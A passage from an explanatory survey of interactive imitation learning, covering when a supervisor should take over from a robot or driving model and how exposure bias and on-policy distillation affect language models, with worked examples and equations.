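A program can decide when the supervisor should take over, so that the person doesn't have to keep watching. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the model's steering would differ from the supervisor's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Whenever the network predicts that it would, the supervisor drives and labels the state.

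In a racing simulator, with a program as the supervisor, SafeDAgger and DAgger each trained on 70,000 new labels over three rounds. SafeDAgger used labels for the states its second network had flagged, while DAgger used labels for a random sample of the states it had visited. After the third round, SafeDAgger's model drove perfectly on the three test tracks, and DAgger's had improved much more slowly. Even before any relabelling, the original clone drove perfectly when the flagging network decided when the supervisor should take over, which it did 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

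However, the flagging network is itself learned, and its predictions may be worst in new kinds of states, where help matters most. A human driver also needs some warning, and Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when they tried predicting the difference one second ahead.

**Disagreement.** Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several networks on the same task and use the spread of their answers as a measure of doubt. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses the method as its baseline, gives the exact rule. If the networks' actions have mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the supervisor's action is $a^*$, the model may act only when

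$$|a^*-\bar a|\le\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma\le\bar\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ and $\bar\sigma$ are limits that the developer chooses. Suppose the supervisor would steer straight and five networks propose −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees. Their mean is exactly right, but only by luck, and the standard deviation of 14 degrees reveals this. The rule compares every action with the supervisor's, so it makes training safer without saving any labels.

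These limits are hard to choose in advance. Kelly and colleagues record how much the networks disagree each time the person takes over, and set the limit to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, runs that started in states where the networks disagreed less than this limit had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that started above it.

**Interruptions.** SafeDAgger may switch control back and forth many times near its threshold. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore count a supervisor's burden as

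$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $D$ is the number of supervisor actions, and $L$ is the time lost per takeover, in steps, while the person stops other work and later returns to it. If $L$ is 20, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 220 steps, but two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 60.

LazyDAgger starts a takeover by SafeDAgger's rule but ends it only when the actual difference between the supervisor's action and the model's falls below a second, lower threshold. It also adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that each takeover covers more states. On three simulated tasks, it performed as well as DAgger with 88% fewer supervisor actions, and it needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. A trained network acted as the supervisor in these tests, so the results show how often interruptions occurred but not how they would affect a person. Longer takeovers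 can also mean more work for the supervisor. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger used more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger.

**Risk.** The difference between two actions is a poor measure of danger. A gripper can take a different path through empty air without harm, but a tiny deviation matters when it closes on an object. To account for this, ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls the supervisor if several networks disagree or if a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal is too low. The model resumes control when its action is close to the supervisor's and the estimated risk is low.

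The developer chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Because there are two triggers, the total can reach 2%. In a test with a 1% budget, disagreement caused takeovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%.

In that test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table gives averages for successful training runs, followed by the finished model's success rate without help.

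| Method | Takeovers per run | Supervisor actions per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interruptions and by far the most supervisor actions. By the burden formula, it burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger if each takeover wastes more time than about 8 steps take, and less than HG-DAgger if it wastes more than about 38 steps' time, not counting the burden of watching. The extra labels may partly explain its higher success rate, but not fully, because a version without the disagreement trigger used 35 supervisor actions per run and succeeded only 49% of the time.

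Results with people were clearer. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger they watched the robots continuously, and with the other methods they played a card-matching game between requests for help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest supervisor actions this time, and its users matched 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 for LazyDAgger and 18 for SafeDAgger. Human takeover works well when one person watches one robot, but with several robots the person's attention limits how well it works.

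**Distance from the usual path.** A more recent method, *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), uses the supervisor's runs to calculate, for each moment of a run, a region that should contain the supervisor's states with a chosen probability, instead of learning a measure of doubt. The supervisor takes over when the model nears or crosses the edge of this region and gives back control once the state is well inside it. The model can therefore act differently from the supervisor as long as it stays inside the region and away from its edge.

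On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, TubeDAgger averaged 84 switches before the model could do the task alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. But its finished model scored lower, at about 9,100 points, compared with 10,800 for EnsembleDAgger and 10,200 for LazyDAgger. The method also requires tracking how far the model is into the run, which is easy for a repeated motion from a fixed start but hard for a drive through traffic. If the region is too wide, the supervisor stops taking over before the model has learned enough.

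*Physical AI* warns of the same trade-off in general terms: fewer interventions may lower the cost, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it unsafe or stop it from finishing its task. The number of interruptions is therefore informative only when reported with the success rate.

**The cost of a mistake.** Liu and colleagues object that such triggers are rules of thumb with no guarantee behind them. In their own method, AdapMen, the supervisor takes over whenever the model's action would cost more than $p$, assuming that the supervisor acts from then on. If this happens in a share $\delta$ of steps, and the trained model has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the stored states, then

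$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;pT+\delta\epsilon T^2.$$

With $p=0$, the supervisor is always in control, $\delta$ is 1, and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$, as in behaviour cloning. This equals 100 for 100 steps and a 1% error rate. If a threshold of 0.01 reduces takeovers to 2% of steps, the bound falls to $1+2=3$.

AdapMen stores only the states in which the supervisor replaced the model's action with a different one, and its proof assumes that retraining leaves the model's action unchanged in all other states. That assumption holds for a table of states and actions, but a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so new labels can easily disturb what it already did correctly. Someone must also be able to estimate how much worse each action would make the outcome.

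### Asking when plausible supervisors disagree

All the methods so far assume that the learner can end a run and start a new one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that gets only one run, with no resets even in training. For example, a program that writes to a company's clients can't restart a relationship after offending one of them.

The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the supervisor chooses actions, each with a prior weight. The list may be infinite. At each step the learner does the following:

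1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the actions that the supervisor has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses assigns to it.
4. These probabilities may sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the supervisor to choose the action.

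Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The rule drops the third. Of the other two, one gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner then goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. It would never ask if the two hypotheses gave identical probabilities, and it would always ask if they had no action in common.

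Write $w$ for the prior weight of the hypothesis that describes the real supervisor, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the learner must ask questions less and less often, although it may never stop. The probability that the true hypothesis is never cut is at least $1-\alpha/w$, or 99% if $\alpha$ is a hundredth of $w$. As long as it hasn't been cut, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the real supervisor would.

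They use this to derive a limit on the probability of a disaster. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the supervisor in charge throughout is also unlikely with the learner in charge. This holds however bad the event is, whereas the bounds in terms of $T$ and $u$ assume that the loss at each step is at most a fixed amount.

The bounds are far too loose for practical use. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the right-hand side is about $4.8\times10^{15}$, so the learner could ask a question at every step for 4.8 quadrillion steps without violating the bound. With the same values, even in a run of one step, the limit on disasters is informative only for events to which the supervisor gives a probability below roughly $e^{-169{,}000}$. The theorems prove that such a learner is possible in principle, but they don't predict how often it would ask.

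The learner asked much less often in a small simulation. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it began with about 531,000 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Three-eighths of the steps required a choice, so the learner asked at about 4% of those steps.

The guarantees depend on the list containing an exact description of the supervisor, which is unrealistic when the supervisor is a person. The developer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the rule may discard the true description, and if it is too small, the learner asks far more often. The limit on disasters also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A group of neural networks that can disagree is a rough practical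 substitute for the list, but they may all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### Supervisors who know more than the model

Asking the supervisor at the right moment doesn't help if the model can't reproduce the answer. In Zhang and Cho's experiments, for instance, the supervisor had direct access to ten variables, including the distances to other cars, while the model had only a camera image.

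Suppose a barrier stands in the middle of the road. In state A only the left lane is open, and in state B only the right. The supervisor knows which from a radio message, but the two states look the same to the model's camera, and each occurs half the time. The labels are −10 degrees in A and +10 degrees in B. A model trained on squared error must choose one angle $x$ for both, and its average loss is

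$$\tfrac12(x+10)^2+\tfrac12(x-10)^2=x^2+100.$$

The loss is lowest at $x=0$, which steers straight into the barrier. Always steering left would be right half the time, but its loss is 200, twice the loss at $x=0$. More rounds of relabelling only add more labels of −10 and +10 in the same proportions.

If the model instead chooses between "left" and "right" and trains on the log loss, it gives each a probability of one half, so it crashes in half of all runs, while the squared-error model crashes in all of them. The sensible action is to stop and look, but the supervisor never needs to, so "stop" never appears as a label. If the penalty is 100 for a crash and 5 for stopping, the average penalty is 100 for the squared-error model, 50 for the log-loss model and 5 for stopping. AggreVaTe could learn to stop if someone tried it during training, because that method records the penalties that follow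 actions instead of the supervisor's preferred action.

Another remedy is to withhold the extra information from the supervisor. A driver with only the camera image would stop too, and the model could copy that. Crick, Osentoski and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration*, with people who guided a robot through a maze over the internet. Some had a full video feed, and others had only what the robot could perceive. The people with less information did worse at the maze themselves but were significantly better teachers. Their robots learned faster, made fewer errors and coped better with new situations.

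If the camera image does contain the missing facts in some form, the model can learn to extract them. Zhang and Cho trained their network to predict the hidden variables as well as the steering, and it easily outperformed a network trained on the driving task alone. This wouldn't work for the radio message, because the image contains no trace of it.

A supervisor's memory is also hidden information, as in the furniture-assembly task, and it can make labels look inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people may label the same state differently when it comes up twice.

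### Wrong labels and changing supervisors

Early in training, the model reaches states that a competent person would never enter. Hoque and colleagues point out that people find it hard to judge the right action in such states without trying it. Suppose the labels are wrong in a fraction $\eta$ of the states the model visits, and the model's action differs from the label in a fraction $\epsilon$. The model's action is then wrong in at most a fraction $\epsilon+\eta$ of those states, and the recoverability bound becomes $uT(\epsilon+\eta)$. With $u=3$, $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a label error rate of 5% raises the bound from 3 to 18.

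Random errors do less damage than this suggests, because they average out. When Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random actions 30% of the time in their grid worlds, the decision trees still reached the supervisor's performance, though they needed more data. Consistent errors don't average out, so if a driver labeling the model's steering always underestimates how sharply to turn back from the edge of the road, the model will learn to steer too gently. A driver who takes control of the car is more likely to notice and correct such an error, because they can see how the car responds.

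Early data can do lasting harm even if every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues construct a task with three junctions and a model that can only turn left at all of them or right at all of them. The supervisor turns left at the first junction, but one time in four the vehicle slips onto the right-hand branch. The next two turns should both be left on the left-hand branch and both be right on the right-hand branch. The model that always turns left is better, averaging half a mistake per run, compared with one for the model that always turns right.

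If training starts from a single demonstration in which the vehicle slips, the labels are left, right, right, so the first model always turns right. Each of its runs produces the same three labels, and DAgger never switches to another model. This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares models only in the states that the runs visited, where always turning left would have made two mistakes per run. Collecting more demonstrations before relabelling begins makes this failure less likely. The chance that the first model always turns right is 25% with one demonstration and less than 2% with five.

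Supervisors can also change during training. A person may still be learning the task, and Kelly and colleagues note that people adapt their driving when the car responds oddly. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* that relabelling still works if the supervisor converges. The model's average regret, measured against the final supervisor's labels, goes to zero even though the model trained on the earlier ones.

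For example, suppose the labels in round $i$ differ from the final supervisor's in $20\%/i$ of states, so 20% in the first round, 10% in the second, and so on. Over 10 rounds the average difference is 5.9%, and over 50 rounds it is 1.8%. If a supervisor keeps switching between two ways of labeling, the average never falls, and the model has no fixed target to learn. A developer can check whether the labels are settling or switching by mixing some old states into each new batch and comparing the new labels with the original ones.

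Balakrishna and colleagues also deliberately use a changing supervisor. A slow planning program improves as it gathers data, while a fast network learns to copy it. The network could then choose actions up to 80 times faster than the planner.

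## Text written after the model's own words

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the terms of control to text generation. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A language model creates its own states by adding each token it writes to the end of the prefix. Nothing else changes until a user or another program replies.

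With text, unlike with a van, we can put the model in a given state immediately and safely by pasting in a prefix. We can also calculate the exact probability that the model would write that prefix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But ordinary text has no supervisor to ask. Whoever wrote a web page can't tell us how they would have continued a different opening, so the page is only a demonstration.

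### Training on correct prefixes

Developers usually train language models on existing text by teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the real tokens that came before, even if it would have written different ones, and its label is the real next token. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with the log loss. Teacher forcing is also fast, because a transformer can process all the positions of an existing text at once but has to write its own text one token at a time.

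In use, a model continues from its own tokens instead of real ones, which causes exposure bias. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias for a student model that copies a teacher model. It is the student's average loss on prefixes it wrote itself, minus its average loss on prefixes the teacher wrote.

### Scheduled sampling

An early remedy was to put some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) randomly chooses the previous token before each prediction. With probability $k$ it uses the real token, and otherwise it uses one the model has just produced. The value of $k$ starts near 1 and falls during training, so the prefixes gradually come to resemble those in actual use.

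The researchers tested scheduled sampling on image captions, scoring each caption by how many short word sequences it shared with captions written by people. The method raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6, and they used it in the system that won a 2015 captioning competition. Inserting random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so part of the benefit may have come from training on noisy prefixes. When the model trained from the start on prefixes made up entirely of its own words, the score fell to 11.2.

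The method resembles DAgger's mixture of supervisor and model, but it doesn't collect new labels. Suppose the original sentence is "The dog barked at the postman" and the model writes "big" as the second word. The prefix is now "The big", but the label for the third word is still "barked". Training therefore makes "The big barked" more likely, whereas a supervisor who saw the new prefix would have written "dog".

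Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Take texts of two words, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $P$ be their true distribution. When the real first word stays in place, the best prediction for the second is $P(x_2\mid x_1)$. When the model's word replaces it, the label still comes from the original text, which has no connection with the new word. The best prediction is then $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of each second word. The model can't tell which case it is in, so if it already chooses first words with the right frequencies, the loss is lowest at

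$$Q(x_2\mid x_1)=k\,P(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-k)\,P(x_2).$$

Suppose half the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". With $k=0.5$, the trained model follows "New" with "York" only 75% of the time and writes "New Angeles" the other 25%. As $k$ approaches zero, the two endings become equally likely after either beginning. The best model would then track its position in the text and ignore the words. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling did well in the competition because training stopped before the model reached this solution.

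Teacher forcing doesn't have this flaw, because with unlimited data and a large enough model, the loss is lowest when the model writes each text with the same probability as the source of the training data.

The original label stays correct in some tasks. For example, the right part-of-speech tag for the fifth word of a sentence doesn't depend on the tag the model gave to the fourth. Bengio and colleagues also tried speech recognition, where each label belongs to a fixed slice of the recording. In sentence parsing, an earlier algorithm that they cite computes a new target to suit the decisions the model has already made, so a program does the relabelling.

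Other researchers tried to avoid the problem. *Professor Forcing* (2016) trains a second network to detect whether the model is being fed real tokens or its own, and trains the model to make the two cases look alike. O'Neill and Bollegala (2018), in *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction*, replace words in the prefix with others of similar meaning. The old label is then more likely to fit, but the new prefixes contain few of the model's real mistakes.

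### How a person can label a model's text

No formula gives the right next word in open-ended writing, so a person has to read what the model wrote and decide what should follow. Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left after a farmer sells half of 12 boxes of 8, and it writes "12 × 8 = 86. Half of 86 is 43." The person can respond in three ways.

A program cuts the model's text after the mistaken "86", and a person continues from there with "That should be 96. Half of 96 is 48." The training data then contain a mistake followed by a recovery. The loss should cover only the person's words, or the model will also be trained on its own "86".

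**Correcting the first error.** The person changes "86" to "96", and the model rewrites everything after it. Interactive machine translation has long worked this way. *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) gives an example in which the user changes the fifth word of a Spanish sentence from "así" to "me". This change also accepts the four words before it, so the system completes the sentence from "¡Bendito sea Dios, que me". The cycle repeats until the user accepts the whole sentence. In some systems, the finished translation becomes new training data.

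**Rewriting the whole output.** The person edits the draft until it is right, which translators call post-editing, and the model trains on the result.

| Method | Prefixes that receive labels | Prefixes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a cut | The model's text up to the cut, including any mistakes, and then that text plus the person's words | What the model would have written after the cut |
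| Correcting the first error | The model's text up to its first error, and then the corrected text plus the model's next attempt | Any text that still contains an error |
| Rewriting the whole output | The model's text up to the first edit, and then the edited version | Any text that still contains an error |

Corrections and rewrites can teach a model to avoid a mistake but not to recover from one, because the person has removed the mistake from every prefix. The exception is a rewrite with the original draft kept in the prompt. This teaches the model to improve a faulty text, but only as a separate step after the draft is written.

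A correction such as "that should be 96" does no harm in a mathematical solution. It would look odd in a letter to a customer, so there it's better to train the model not to make the mistake.

Working strictly from left to right can be slow when a sentence contains several errors. *Correct-and-Memorize* (2019) therefore uses a decoder that works in both directions, so that each revision can change the whole sentence. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) has the user edit only the words the system is uncertain about. Like the robot methods that call for help, this saves effort but misses the mistakes the system makes with confidence.

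### The price of 60,000 words

Suppose a company wants to train a model to write 600-word letters and can pay people to write 60,000 words. They could write 100 complete letters or add 50 words to each of 1,200 beginnings written by the model.

This estimate assumes that people write 20 words a minute, read 250 words a minute and earn $40 an hour. The writing takes 50 hours either way, but people writing continuations must also read each beginning. If the cuts fall at random in the first 550 words, the beginnings average 275 words and take 22 hours to read in total.

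| | 100 full letters | 1,200 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Reading | none | 22 hours |
| Cost | $2,000 | $2,880 |
| Separate pieces of the model's own writing | none | 1,200 |

The continuations cost 44% more. If each of the model's letters has one serious mistake, equally likely to be anywhere in the letter, about 550 of the 1,200 beginnings will contain it. The writers will show how to recover from the mistake in each of those, while the 100 full letters will contain no recoveries.

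Only the first word of each continuation labels a state that the model reached alone. For later words, the prefix also contains the person's words. Those later labels are still useful because the retrained model should reach similar states once it has learned the first few words.

Most of the extra cost disappears if a person reads each model letter once and writes a continuation at 12 points in it, one every 50 words. Reading then takes less than four hours in total and the price falls to about $2,150, but the data come from only 100 different letters.

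Few continuations reach the end of a letter, so they give the model few examples of how to close one. A continuation should include the end-of-text marker only if the letter ends there. Otherwise, the model may learn to stop after 50 words. Full letters are a better use of money if the model hasn't yet learned what a good letter looks like. If it usually starts well and then goes wrong, most of the money should go to continuations.

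### Does exposure bias matter?

Training a model on labels for its own outputs is worth the extra effort only if the model does noticeably worse after its own words than after real text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no noticeable difference between its continuations of real text and of its own. Even after shuffled words, the model was soon writing fairly good sentences.

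Automatic scores and human ratings both showed only small differences between what the model wrote after real text and what it wrote after its own. Starting from real text improved the automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, and this gain didn't grow meaningfully as the prefix went from 20 to 60 words. When people rated 20-word continuations from 0 to 5, the two kinds differed by 0.02 to 0.04 points in quality and by 0.11 to 0.13 points in how well they fitted the preceding text. Shuffling the prefix reduced one automatic score by 6% to 10%, so the test could detect damage, but the damage faded as the model wrote more.

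He and colleagues also argue that exposure bias requires an unlikely kind of model, one that often writes beginnings it continues badly. Training makes a model write common beginnings most often, and it has seen the most continuations for those.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings to a length of up to 512 tokens, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia acted as the supervisor. The researchers compared GPT-2's total error on its own text with the total predicted from its error rate on real text. The total on its own text grew almost quadratically with length. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, its total error was 61% higher than predicted, and it often repeated the same sentence. The excess was 39% with ordinary random sampling and 25% when the sampling was more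 random.

How tokens are chosen doesn't affect the error rate on real text, so Arora and colleagues attribute these differences to accumulating errors. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, was a poor guide to the accumulated error.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the predicted error, while the worst-case bound for 512 steps would allow 512 times as much. The study by He and colleagues mainly used random sampling and prefixes of up to 60 words, where any accumulation would be much smaller. Arora and colleagues' supervisor may also have inflated the excess. It had extra training on Wikipedia and the model did not, so some of the growing disagreement could come from the model's text drifting away from Wikipedia's style.

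The effect of an error also depends on the kind of text. Wang and colleagues distinguish "bridges", where the next token must be exact, from "gardens", where many tokens would do. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a calculation, but changing "excellent" to "great" rarely matters. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, so He and colleagues' test probably contained few bridges, whereas mathematics has many more.

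### What newer models do

Effects are much larger in recent tests on mathematics. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared 87 pairs of solution openings of similar length. Models solved the problem in 48% of cases when they started from an expert's text and in 33% when they started from their own. The expert's opening also contained the start of a correct plan, so the gap reflects useful hints as well as the absence of mistakes.

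*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers took failed attempts at competition problems that each model could sometimes solve, kept the first 15% of each attempt, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started afresh, though they could still recover from some of these beginnings. For one model, letting parallel attempts exchange short summaries narrowed the gap from 20 points to 8.

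How far the text has gone wrong matters too. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but past some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "wait" to the model's text made little difference, while adding a user message such as "Solve with a different way" helped much more.

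This suggests that the model could often have solved the problem but didn't while continuing its own text. The full method automatically chooses where to cut and adds the message "Resolve this concisely." It raised average accuracy from 37% to 55% across four models and six sets of problems. Some of the gain may come from brevity, because the new text had to fit within the original length limit and a late cut leaves little room.

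*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classified 89% of 484 reasoning errors as early mistakes that the model never undid. This doesn't show that recovery is rare, because the count excludes attempts in which the model recovered and reached the right answer.

Later errors may also come from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), changing a fact the model had committed to cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but whether the inserted fact was true made no detectable difference. The models lacked knowledge of the subject, and a correct prefix can't supply all of it.

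Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that required no knowledge or planning. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list in the prompt, and added that number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new step as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

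The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but their own past mistakes affected them just as much. The effect of past mistakes disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text treats a history full of errors as a pattern to continue. This differs from making errors because a state is unfamiliar. If human texts with many wrong sums tend to contain more wrong sums later, even a perfect predictor of human text would make more mistakes after early errors, and training on more human text wouldn't help. Training on a supervisor's labels would help, because they give the right sum regardless of earlier errors.

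Reasoning helped in the running-total task, where the model reasoned afresh at every turn and didn't refer to its earlier answers. Bad beginnings hurt reasoning models in the competition problems, where the mistake was part of the reasoning itself, so the model had no clean point from which to restart.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written counter stayed accurate over long runs when the model only had to add one at each step. Most of these tests used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may overstate the problem for the strongest models of late 2026.

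Training can directly improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts practice runs from the beginnings of failed solutions, which helps models recover from misleading early reasoning. This covers the same states as having a person continue the text after a mistake, but the model learns from a check of the final answer instead of the person's words. Most letters have no such check, so a person or a stronger model has to show how the text should continue.

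## Token-by-token labels from a stronger model

In on-policy distillation, a stronger language model supervises a weaker one. "Distillation" means copying one model's behaviour into another, usually smaller one, and "on-policy" means that the smaller model writes the texts that the stronger one labels. The stronger model processes each text once to compute the probability of every possible next token at every position, which is much cheaper than paying people to write continuations.

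### One round of training

Thinking Machines Lab describes the cycle as follows:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The supervisor computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens, given the text before it.
3. A program takes the logarithm of the supervisor's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the model's. The result is the token's score.
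4. An update makes tokens with positive scores likelier and tokens with negative scores less likely. The model then writes new answers.

If the model writes "12 × 8 = 86", having given "86" a probability of 0.3, and the supervisor gives it 0.001, the score for "86" is $\ln(0.001/0.3)$, or about −5.7. The supervisor can score an unfinished answer, so training can use just the first part of a long solution, whereas a grader who checks final answers needs the solution to be finished.

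Each score affects only its own token. A token that causes an error 50 words later is not penalized for it unless the supervisor already gives that token a low probability. The lab could have passed later penalties back to earlier tokens, much as AggreVaTe counts an action's later effects, but found that this didn't help in practice.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It has two versions, depending on which distribution comes first. For a prefix $s$, a supervisor $\pi^*$ and a model $\pi$, they are

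$$\text{forward: }\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a\mid s)}.$$

Both are zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose only three tokens can follow a prefix. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the model gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The third token adds nothing because the two agree on it, so

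$$\text{forward}=0.49\ln\tfrac{0.49}{0.90}+0.49\ln\tfrac{0.49}{0.08}\approx-0.298+0.888=0.59,$$

$$\text{reverse}=0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.49}+0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.49}\approx0.547-0.145=0.40.$$

Most of the forward KL comes from the second token, which the model gives less probability than the supervisor does, and most of the reverse KL comes from the first token, which the model gives more. The difference between forward and reverse KL is clearer in two other models.

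| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.98, 0, 0.02 | infinite | 0.68 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The second model never writes one of the supervisor's two most likely tokens. This makes its forward KL infinite, but its reverse KL rises only to 0.68. Half the time, the third model writes a token that the supervisor almost never uses. Its forward KL is about the same as the first model's, but its reverse KL is three times as high. Forward KL therefore mainly penalises leaving out tokens the supervisor might write, while reverse KL mainly penalises writing tokens the supervisor wouldn't.

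A model trained on reverse KL may reproduce only one of the supervisor's ways of responding. This does little harm on math problems, where one sound method is enough, but it can make stories or dialogue repetitive.

The scores in step 3 estimate reverse KL. In the example, the first token scores −0.61, the second +1.81 and the third 0. Weighted by how often the model writes each token, the scores average −0.40, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. The first token gets a negative score every time, although the supervisor gives no other token a higher probability. A good token can therefore get a negative score because the model writes it too often.

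### From translation to reasoning

Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, adapted DAgger to text so that a small, fast translation model could copy a slower, better one, the supervisor. They first checked that the supervisor could improve translations the small model had begun. When the supervisor finished them, they scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The small model scored 28.6 alone and the supervisor 33.8, so the supervisor's help closed just over half the gap.

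Their method, ImitKD, mixes existing translations with the model's own in each training batch, and the model's share grows over time. The label at each position is either the supervisor's most probable next token or its probabilities for all possible next tokens. The table gives BLEU scores for a two-layer network translating German into English.

| Texts used in training | One token as the label | Full probabilities as the label |
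|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| The supervisor's translations | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Human translations mixed with the model's own | 33.3 | 33.7 |

Using the model's own text helped in both columns, but most of the improvement came from using full probabilities on human text, and the model's own text then added only 0.7 points. ImitKD's gain was largest for long sentences, as the theory of compounding error predicts. The gain nearly disappeared on a dataset of 4.5 million sentence pairs, where cloning the supervisor's translations scored 24.9 and ImitKD scored 24.6 or 25.3, depending on which existing translations were in the mixture.

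Two methods from 2023 extended the idea. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced GKD (generalised knowledge distillation), which can train a model entirely on its own texts and lets the developer choose forward KL, reverse KL or a blend. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, uses reverse KL and treats distillation as reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts to which the supervisor assigns a higher probability.

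These methods compare the full sets of probabilities, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 10,000-token solution involves 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. Thinking Machines Lab's version needs only 10,000 from each, one per token.

### Results and costs

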